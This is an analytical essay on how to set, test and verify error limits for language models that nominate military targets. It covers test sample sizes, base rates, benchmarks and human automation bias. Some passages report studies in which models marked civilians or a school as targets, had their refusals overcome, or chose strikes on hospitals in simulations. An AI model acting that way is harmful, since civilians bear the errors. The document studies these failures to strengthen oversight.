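A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided to stop using types with a failure rate above 1%, with full effect from 2019. FAS's *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* describes this as a requirement that nobody could waive. In November 2017 the Pentagon replaced the policy with one that lets commanders use the less reliable types in extreme situations and sets no deadline for replacing them. That was still the latest policy in March 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). The 1% limit is still used to distinguish "reliable" from "unreliable" types, and the United States continues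 to buy weapons that it says meet it.

The 1% figure is attractive as a precedent because it is simple, public and intended to protect civilians. But it measures a mechanical fault that engineers can count on a test range, where nobody disputes whether a bomb exploded. It doesn't measure whether the force aimed at the right place. Even for this fault, the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* gives rates of 2% to 40%, depending on the weapon and the conditions of use. A language model's error rate is likely to vary with conditions too, so anyone setting a 1% limit would need to specify where and on what material the model must meet it. The history is also a warning, since the Pentagon dropped a supposedly unwaivable limit a little over a year before it was due to take effect.

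A fuze sets off a warhead, and it must not do so while soldiers are carrying or firing the weapon. The US standard allows a fuze to arm by accident no more than once in a million before launch, once in 10,000 before it leaves the launch tube and once in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away, according to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing (Redington, 2024). An earlier edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, applies the limits only until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". These figures show that armed forces can work to very strict limits when the likely victims are their own troops. They don't show that a targeting system could meet such limits, because it, unlike a fuze, has to recognise enemies who are trying to hide.

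The method behind the fuze limits applies to language models better than the numbers do. Testing millions of fuzes would be impractical, so engineers list the ways a fuze could fail, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. If a fuze fails only when two independent locks both fail, and each lock fails once in 1,000 times, the fuze fails once in a million times. Redington explains that engineers may assume the software in a fuze always fails, as long as a separate lock brings the total risk below the limit.

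One way to test a targeting process is to assume that every nomination from the model is wrong and ask how many the remaining checks would stop. This assumption is pessimistic for a model that is usually right, but it would show whether the safety of the process depends on the model. Multiplying the error rates of the model and the checks to get an overall rate works only if their errors are independent. A reviewer who consults the same outdated map as the model is not an independent check.

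The non-combatant casualty cut-off value comes from collateral damage estimation. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that it is the highest number of civilian deaths a commander may expect from a strike without asking for higher approval. The United States and its allies used such values in the war against the Islamic State. American officials described a stricter rule to Khan, under which they would discard a target if the estimated civilian deaths exceeded the value.

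A cut-off value concerns the harm expected from attacking a lawful target, so it is not an error rate. It is also applied to an estimate, which can be wrong. At Tokhar, the Americans believed that no civilians were present, so the strike would have passed even with a cut-off value of zero. For planned strikes, analysts usually calculated the estimate by computer from the type of building, the weapon and the population density. For urgent strikes, they often relied on a quick look at video, and some scans for civilians lasted as little as 11 seconds.

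A force could usefully copy the practice of tying a number to the rank of the approving officer. For example, a junior officer could approve nominations with a probability above 0.99, a general would decide on those between 0.95 and 0.99, and anything lower would be rejected. Dorsey warns that such numbers can replace officers' judgment, because officers may anchor on them and approve whatever meets the threshold. That is a good reason to treat the number only as a condition for considering a nomination.

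### Limiting the total

The number of people at risk depends on how many targets a system nominates as well as on its error rate. If 5% of nominations are wrong, a system that makes 30 nominations an hour produces 1.5 wrong ones an hour, and a system that makes 80 produces four. A 1% error rate across the 13,000 targets reported in the first month of the Iran war would mean 130 wrong targets. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) argues that AI can supply targets so quickly that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk.

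A force could instead start with the number of wrong nominations it will risk in a period and divide that by the number of nominations it expects. If the cap is ten wrong nominations a day, the maximum error rate is 1% at 1,000 nominations a day and 0.2% at 5,000. GZERO Media reports these two volumes as Maven's daily capacity before and after it had language models. A force that used all the extra capacity would need to cut its error rate by four-fifths to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

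Software can have a lower error rate than human analysts and still make more wrong nominations. Suppose analysts make 100 nominations a day and 4% are wrong, while software makes 1,000 and 2% are wrong. The software's error rate is half the analysts', but it produces 20 wrong nominations a day instead of four. Its supporters could reply that it also finds about ten times as many lawful targets, some of which would have killed people. That reply is reasonable if the extra targets are rocket launchers, but weaker if they are junior militants whom nobody would have looked for without the software.

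A force that makes only 20 nominations in a day could get half of them wrong and stay within a daily cap of ten errors. A force might also reach the cap by noon and then face a real emergency. It therefore needs a limit on the error rate as well as a cap on the total, and whichever is stricter at the time applies. It also needs a senior officer who can authorise an exception and must record the reason.

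Wrong nominations also differ in how many people they endanger. At the sites in the New York Times investigation, misidentification accounted for 17% of incidents but nearly a third of casualties, so those incidents caused more than twice as many casualties on average as the others. A cap that counts an apartment block and a lone motorcyclist as one error each would not reflect this difference. Counting the people at risk would be better, but it depends on estimates of who is inside a building, which are often badly wrong.

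### The case against any threshold

In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules that prevent AI from being the main basis for decisions about life and death. The group argues that the law of war is built around people making morally engaged decisions, and that processing whole populations as data violates human dignity.

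On this view, lowering the error rate does not solve the problem. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 men, of whom 999 are fighters and one is a civilian, and officers approve the whole list without checking it. Nobody has judged any of the men individually, even the lawful targets. The civilian's family could learn only that he was killed because he resembled other people. An army that announces a 0.1% limit promises that such deaths will be rare, but the objection is to killing anyone without a person first judging his case.

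There is also the practical objection that an official limit makes the practice respectable and encourages officers to stop checking. Lavender is the best evidence for this. According to Abraham's sources, once a sample had shown 90% accuracy, officers no longer had to look at the intelligence behind each name. Article 36 adds that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits to civilians should not outweigh harm that has already happened.

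The main reply is that people also kill civilians by mistake, and that refusing a tool that would reduce those mistakes also leads to deaths. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) cites the 2015 American attack on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crootof blames both on confirmation bias, meaning operators read ambiguous evidence as proof of what they already believed. More time did not reliably help either. In Khan's sample, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance.

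Delay can also kill. A launcher may fire while analysts are still discussing it, and intelligence goes out of date while a force waits. Before the battle for the Syrian city of Tabqa in 2017, commanders held back strikes on two suspected headquarters until allied troops advanced, then attacked based on single reports that were months old. At least ten civilians died in the strikes on the city. Software that flagged the age of those reports might have saved those civilians.

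These cases show that the human process is bad, but not that AI nominations would improve it. Crootof thinks AI could make confirmation bias worse by adding speed and scale, and wants the Pentagon to redesign the whole decision process. The improvement in Afghanistan after 2009 came from better planning, so people can improve the process without AI. Lewis, who has argued that AI could protect civilians, told Khan that the military develops precise weapons but "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". He said it uses them to make attacks it could not make before. If it treats AI the same way, a lower error rate will not necessarily reduce civilian deaths.

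The dispute is partly about what counts as the main basis for a decision. If an officer approves a name after 20 seconds, the model's output is clearly the main basis, and Article 36's objection is very strong. The objection is weaker if analysts have built a case from their own sources and use a model only to translate a document. A force that rejected every threshold for AI nominations, and so banned them, would still need error limits for other uses such as translation.

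The evidence of human error supports software that looks for civilians more than software that looks for targets. In January 2017, an American strike in Mosul partly collapsed a building, and aircraft then hit it again. Footage reviewed later showed four adults and four children moving in the rubble between the two strikes, though the strike team had reported no civilians. A program that raised an alarm at that point could have stopped the second strike, and a false alarm would have delayed it. Officers would still have to look for themselves, since a missing alarm would not prove that a building was empty. The same formula applies to such a program, but it gives a very different threshold. If overlooking civilians is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the program should raise the alarm whenever it estimates more than a 1% chance that civilians are present.

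## Measuring the error rate before use

Once a force has chosen a maximum error rate, it has to find out whether the system stays below it, preferably before relying on the system in an attack. As in factory quality control, testers try the system on a sample of cases, count the failures and calculate how far the sample's error rate could be from the true rate.

1. Define the task and the conditions. "Nominates buildings in a city from machine-translated reports, with analysts writing prompts under time pressure" is specific enough to test, but "supports targeting" is not.
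2. Build cases for which the testers know the ground truth and the system doesn't.
3. Draw test cases at random from material like that in real use, with the same mix of lawful targets and civilians.
4. Run the system and score its output by rules written beforehand, counting abstentions separately.
5. Report the error rate with an interval, meaning a range of true rates that fit the sample.

If the limit applies to nominations, testers have to run the whole system, and only its nominations count as cases. A system that nominates one building in ten has to examine about 3,000 buildings to give testers 300 nominations to score.

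### Ground truth in war

Targeting errors are harder to detect than factory defects because an army may never learn who was living in a house it bombed. The evidence is often under rubble or in enemy territory, and witnesses may have fled. Even when a body is identified, the two sides may disagree about whether the dead man was a fighter.

Checking the system against the army's intelligence files is circular if the system learned from the same files. Suppose a militant gave his phone to his brother, and the files still list the phone as the militant's. The system nominates the brother, and the checker looks up the number in the files and marks the nomination correct. If 15% of nominations are wrong, and two-thirds of those errors come from bad records that the checkers also use, the check will find an error rate of only 5%. The officers' published accounts of the check on Lavender don't make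 clear what evidence the staff used, so outsiders can't tell how much this problem affected the 90% figure.

Better answers come from evidence the system never saw. In an exercise, the testers park the vehicles themselves, so they know which are military. In an old case, captured records or a visit to the site may have settled what a building was. Testers can also invent a file of reports and phone calls about a building after deciding what it is used for. But exercises lack real civilians, and invented files tend to be tidier than real ones. Old cases are unrepresentative because investigators mostly visit places where somebody reported civilian deaths, and a force seldom learns the truth about buildings it decided not to bomb.

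A language model may also have read the answers during its training. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) checks for this in a test that asks models to work out where anonymous social media users live, using a dataset that has been public since 2010. The researchers also gave the models the pseudonyms of 185 users without any of their posts. No model did better than always guessing New York City, so the models had probably not memorised the dataset. A simpler safeguard is to keep the test cases private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is taking this approach with a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

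Answer keys contain mistakes too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-examined samples from 15 widely used tests of language models. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. About 5% of one set of school maths problems were faulty, as were up to 30% of the questions in some reading tests. The true figures could be higher, because this method misses any faulty answer that all the models gave.

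An answer key with 5% errors cannot confirm a 1% error rate, because even a perfect system would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. Testers would also be wrong to blame every failure on the key. When Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions, they found real failures that those questions had hidden, and on most of the tests no model answered everything correctly.

Scoring adds its own errors. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, using language models to score the answers against checklists written by experts in military law. On a trial sample of 27 scenarios, the five candidate judges agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average and marked about 6% of lawful answers as violations. Without the checklists, agreement fell to 71%. Even with the checklists, scoring with such a judge would produce an error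 rate of about 8% for a model whose true rate was 2%, because most of the recorded errors would be false alarms.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the system makes n nominations in a test and all of them are right. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, to a close approximation,

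p = 3/n.

A force needs about 300 test cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Each error in the test raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

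Before starting, testers should decide how many errors to allow. Under a rule of "no errors in 300", a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors would pass such a system more often and still reject bad ones just as reliably.

The test is weaker if a developer can retake it with new versions of a system. A system that is wrong exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If its developer submits 20 versions that are no better than the first, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reviewers should ask how many versions failed before one passed.

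When a test does find errors, the interval shows how precise the result is. With 30 errors in 300 cases, the measured rate is 10%. The standard error, a measure of how much this figure would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

The earlier rough range for Lavender's sample, 6.6% to 13.4%, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. A more accurate method, which accounts for error rates not falling below zero, gives roughly 7% to 14%.

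A system whose 95% confidence interval includes 10% has neither met nor clearly failed a 10% limit. If the force requires evidence that the system meets the limit, the upper end of the interval has to be below 10%, which allows no more than about 19 errors in 300 cases. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases.

### When fighters are rare

The calculations above apply to a system's nominations. If a developer instead reports a detection rate and a false-positive rate, testers have to convert them into the share of nominations that are wrong. With the same two rates, that share is larger when fighters are rarer.

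A hypothetical system scans a population of 1,000,000 people, 2% of whom are fighters. It detects 95% of the fighters and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 28,800 people flagged, 9,800 are civilians, or about 34%. The share is this high because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, even though the system wrongly flags only 1 civilian in 100.

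The share of nominations that are wrong therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. If the testers had used 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same system would have flagged 475 fighters and five civilians, and they would have reported that about 1% of its nominations were wrong, only because the base rate was higher. Testers who can't reproduce the real mix can measure separately what share of fighters and what share of civilians the system flags, then calculate the share of wrong nominations as above. But they then need a good estimate of the base rate, which in a war is often a guess. If only 0.5% of the population were fighters, about 68% of those flagged would be civilians.

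To cut the share of wrong nominations to 1% in the original example, the system could flag no more than about 190 of the 980,000 civilians, or roughly one in 5,100. By the rule for clean runs, testers would need to run the system on more than 15,000 known civilians without it flagging any of them to show that it meets this limit.

### Why the rate in use can be higher

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble those in real use. War undermines both assumptions.

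Errors often share a cause. Suppose 300 test nominations come from 30 neighbourhoods, ten from each, and the system relies on one map per neighbourhood. If a bad map makes all ten nominations wrong and a good one makes all ten right, the test really contains 30 independent cases. A clean run would then show only that the error rate is below about 10%. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

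n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of cases in each group and r is how strongly errors within a group go together, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55, and a clean run shows an error rate below about 5.5%.

In DASH-2, a US Air Force experiment with AI planning software, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but to only about 20 problems. For predicting how well the software would do on a new problem, the effective sample size is much closer to 20 than to 6,000. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one fault caused over two-thirds of the invalid ones. A reviewer who treated those errors as unrelated would have badly overestimated how much the test had shown.

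Conditions also change, and performance changes with them. Li and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on "decision quality", which covers choosing targets, allocating and timing forces, and protecting the force's own troops. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.94 in open or desert country but 0.80 in cities, where there are more civilians. Its average fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40% of the information in a scenario removed, and to 0.52 with 60% removed. The models' responses rarely became more cautious or included requests for clarification. They tended to rely on whatever simple figure remained, such as the number of troops on each side.

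Rewording a prompt can change a model's advice, even when the meaning stays the same. In an early test, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They gave each model the same prompt 20 times and compared the meaning of every pair of answers. The models often gave substantially different recommendations. For most of them, rewording the prompt could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. Testers should run each case several times, using the different wordings officers might use, and treat the results as one group rather than as independent cases.

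An enemy will deliberately try to make the system fail. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48, a much steeper drop than when the same share was missing. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. The conflicting reports were spread at random, but a real enemy would look for the lie that works best and repeat it. A system that fails on one case in 1,000 in a random sample may fail nearly every time against an enemy who has found that case. No number of random cases can rule this out, so a force also needs testers who try to deceive the system.

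Finally, the model may change after the test, even if its name stays the same. Engineers sometimes compress a model, storing its internal numbers less precisely, so that it runs on a small computer near the front. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the legal compliance of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 31% to 7.5% after strong compression. Staff may also switch to a different model. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on its general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal isn't a targeting system, but it shows how quickly staff can start using a model that nobody tested for their task.

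### What the published tests measured

Several groups have tested language models on military tasks. Knowledge of the rules is the easiest thing to test. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

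Even the best models therefore got about one question in 22 wrong, but that figure is a poor guide to how often they would nominate the wrong target. One sample question is about an official's duty to answer queries about a general's financial disclosure. Language models also drafted the questions from the official texts, which is another possible source of circularity. The researchers had people check the questions and used three families of models to write them, but models still missed the questions written by GPT most often and those written by Gemini least often. Johns and colleagues say that the test leaves out uncertain sensor data and deception by an enemy. *SALUTE* (2026), a newer set of eight tasks on doctrine and military news, has a similar limit, since a model that mistakes a school for a barracks could still correctly answer its question about why GPS makes it less urgent to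 survey artillery positions.

Other tests measure what models choose to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each for GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per turn for each country from a menu of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

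| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |

With only 30 simulations per model, the true rate behind the 16.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The figures also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per simulation, so LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in about 1.4% of its choices. Neither figure is the error rate a reviewer needs, because the menu labelled the hospital as a hospital and the models didn't mistake it for something else. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no baseline for acceptable behaviour, such as the choices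 of human officers.

Li and colleagues used scenarios closer to real decisions, with human shields, protected buildings and incomplete information. The share of recommendations that complied with the law ranged from 31% for Llama-3.2-3B to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most violations seem to have happened because the model failed to identify a legal constraint that applied. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. But three of the nine models also served as the judges, and two of those three ranked first and second. Those rankings may be deserved, but a procurement test should use judges that are not among the models being tested. The best model's 8% violation rate is also not a rate of wrong nominations, because across all the models only 46% of violations involved attacks on protected sites or indiscriminate attacks on civilians.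 The rest were mostly disproportionate force or forbidden weapons.

The most recent test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), has attracted attention for what the models would do when asked. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published it in November. The test asked models to mark targets in drone images, report people during a simulated drone survey, and mark and rank targets in real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian town where an American strike hit a school. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and many marked the school. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked. When models refused, the researchers could usually overcome the refusal.

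These results don't prove that the models are inaccurate, because Vals AI says it did not specifically test how accurately they pick targets, whether they obey the law of war or how they would perform within the US military's own working procedures. Most of the drone scenes were also computer-generated. Calculating an error rate would require counting the objects each model marked and how many of those it should not have marked, in scenes with a mix of soldiers and civilians like that on a real battlefield. The marked ambulances show that such errors happen, which is enough reason to measure how often they occur.

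Anthropic's tests have the firmest ground truth. In one, models had to link social media accounts belonging to the same person and sort people into categories, such as people of interest, their associates and everyone else. The researchers had generated the data for all 200 tasks, so they knew the right answers. They scored the models with F1, a measure that combines the share of nominations that are right with the share of true targets found. F1 is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether the errors are wrong nominations or missed targets, which is what a reviewer most wants to know. A system that finds every target but is wrong in 18% of its nominations gets an F1 of about 0.90, and so does one that makes no wrong nominations but misses 18% of the targets.

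Anthropic also tested whether models could work out where people were, though it says the tests don't closely emulate locating someone on a battlefield. The best model's median error was 37 kilometres on 6,000 photographs and about 20 kilometres on users' posts. Both errors are much too large for choosing a building to attack. At least one model placed 135 of the users within a kilometre of home, but Anthropic judged 23 of those answers to be mostly lucky guesses. A target nomination can also be right by luck, so testers should check the reasons for at least a sample of the correct ones.

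Defence bodies have published less. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which included the 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, are the most relevant recent example. In DASH-2, software produced detailed plans of attack about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options.

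The results were better in DASH-3. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made, which took about 19 minutes. The colonel in charge said the team saw no hallucinations. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. These results are strong evidence that software can outperform people at planning, but the 97% is for the best system, not a typical one. If DASH-3 also had only about 20 independent problems, seeing no hallucinations would be consistent with a true rate of up to 14% of problems. More importantly, a viable plan to attack the wrong building would still count as a success.

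### The missing measurement

A reviewer deciding whether a model meets a 3% limit needs to know what share of its nominations are wrong, measured on the exact version and system that officers will use. The figure should come from several hundred cases like those expected in the intended theatre, with ground truth from independent evidence. No published test provides such a figure. Anthropic's test has good ground truth but doesn't cover battlefield cases. Li and colleagues use real wars but score advice about a whole operation. The Air Force tested plans of attack, but not whether the targets were lawful.

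The main obstacle to measuring the error rate before use is establishing what hundreds of buildings and people really were without relying on the intelligence that the system itself uses. A large military can afford to prepare 300 or even 3,000 test cases. Li and colleagues needed three to five hours of checking and expert work for each scenario. At that rate, 300 cases would take 900 to 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year, and 3,000 would take one person five to eight years. Once the cases exist, testing a new model on them is quick, as long as its developer hasn't seen them, so thorough testing is less likely than it may seem to leave a force with outdated models.

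A military force may already have secretly measured a language model's error rate before using it in targeting. But no one can tell from public evidence whether any language model used in targeting would meet an error limit of 1%, or even 10%.

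## Whether human review catches the model's errors

A test of the model alone can't show how many of its mistakes would end in an attack, because people review its nominations first. If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, one nomination in 100 is a mistake that gets through. If they catch only 40%, six in 100 are. The share of nominations that are undetected mistakes is

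e × (1 − c),

where e is the share of nominations that are wrong and c is the catch rate, the fraction of wrong nominations that reviewers reject.

| | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of nominations are wrong | 1 in 100 gets through | 6 in 100 get through |
| 2% of nominations are wrong | 0.2 in 100 get through | 1.2 in 100 get through |

A force that will accept one undetected mistake in 100 nominations could use a model that is wrong 10% of the time if its reviewers catch 90% of the errors. If they catch only half, the model can be wrong at most 2% of the time. The force can't know which models are accurate enough until it has measured what share of errors its reviewers catch. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be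 enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

The share of the model's errors that reviewers catch means little without the share of correct nominations they reject. Reviewers who reject everything catch every error but also block every lawful attack. If 10% of nominations are wrong, reviewers who reject 40% at random catch 40% of the errors, but 10% of the nominations they approve are still wrong because they reject correct and incorrect ones at the same rate.

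The catch rate can also fall as the model improves. People made more automation-bias errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, according to a research review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 90% to 40%. The number of mistakes that get through would rise slightly, from 1 to 1.2 per 100 decisions.

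### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. An officer might approve an attack on a warehouse because the model reports rockets there, even though a document in the folder shows they are gone. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning. If the model usually warns of nearby schools and doesn't this time, the officer may not look at the map. The share of wrong nominations that officers catch measures only errors of commission. To measure errors of omission, testers have to remove warnings that should have appeared and count how often officers notice.

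People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Distrusting the model by default is therefore also unsafe, because a reviewer may ignore its warnings. False alarms are a common cause of this distrust, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws.

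People may distrust a machine's moral judgment and still believe the intelligence it gives them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found the adviser "useful for intel". Target nominations usually reach officers as intelligence, so moral distrust of machines may do little to help them catch a wrong nomination.

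### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion that they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were randomly right or wrong.

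In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their first answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A random suggestion contradicts someone's first answer about half the time, and few people switch when an adviser agrees with them, so participants probably gave way in a little under half of the disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn count a switch whether it corrected a mistake or introduced one, so these figures don't show how often people catch bad advice. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice.

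People with a moderate background in AI had the highest estimated chance of switching after AI advice, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make reviewers more trusting, though the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to reveal that advice was wrong, cadets who received wrong AI advice switched to it about 8% of the time, and civilians about 18%. These figures adjust for differences such as practice scores.

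This is the most encouraging result about future officers, but it does not mean that cadets caught 92% of the AI's errors. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the cadet had no reason to switch, so the error does not count as automation bias. The study also can't show why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but background in AI did not predict fewer errors once the analysis accounted for who was a cadet.

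Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of these rounds, about the same as civilians. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and about 258 of the suggestions should have been correct. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that cadets refused almost nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, most of those cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

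Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds each. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

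When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Accuracy fell from 72% for their first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than chance. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

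Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model real military procedure. Its participants had nothing to check, because the symbol was gone. The experiment is most relevant to a force whose officers see a recommendation but not the intelligence behind it, as in the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza. (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.)

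Advice about weapons can mislead people too. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a paper mock-up of a display for the US Navy's Tomahawk missile. Operators could redirect a new version of the missile in flight. Sixty-four engineering students chose which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student chose once from a table of options and once from a table that also showed the computer's ranking of the best three. Half of the students received intelligence that the computer had not considered and that made its first choice wrong.

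The ranking made the students faster but not significantly more accurate. The students chose wrongly more often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain dropped the ranking from their next prototype and kept the software that listed which missiles could reach the target. They also cite an experiment on pilots dealing with ice, in which a computer's advice helped when it was right, but when it was wrong, pilots who received it did worse than pilots who didn't. A targeting force could likewise let a language model collect the reports on a warehouse without recommending an attack, though the model could still leave out a crucial report.

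### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, trained crews failed to catch two fatal classification errors by the Patriot air-defence system's software. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

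According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

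Automation bias was one of several causes. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. A more sceptical crew might still have fired, since nothing on their screens marked the aircraft as friendly.

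US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is more worrying than carelessness, because if the procedure is to trust the machine, replacing the crew won't improve the review. Hawley adds that earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training never covered this. Officers who review a language model's nominations would similarly need to know which errors it tends to make.

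The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions.

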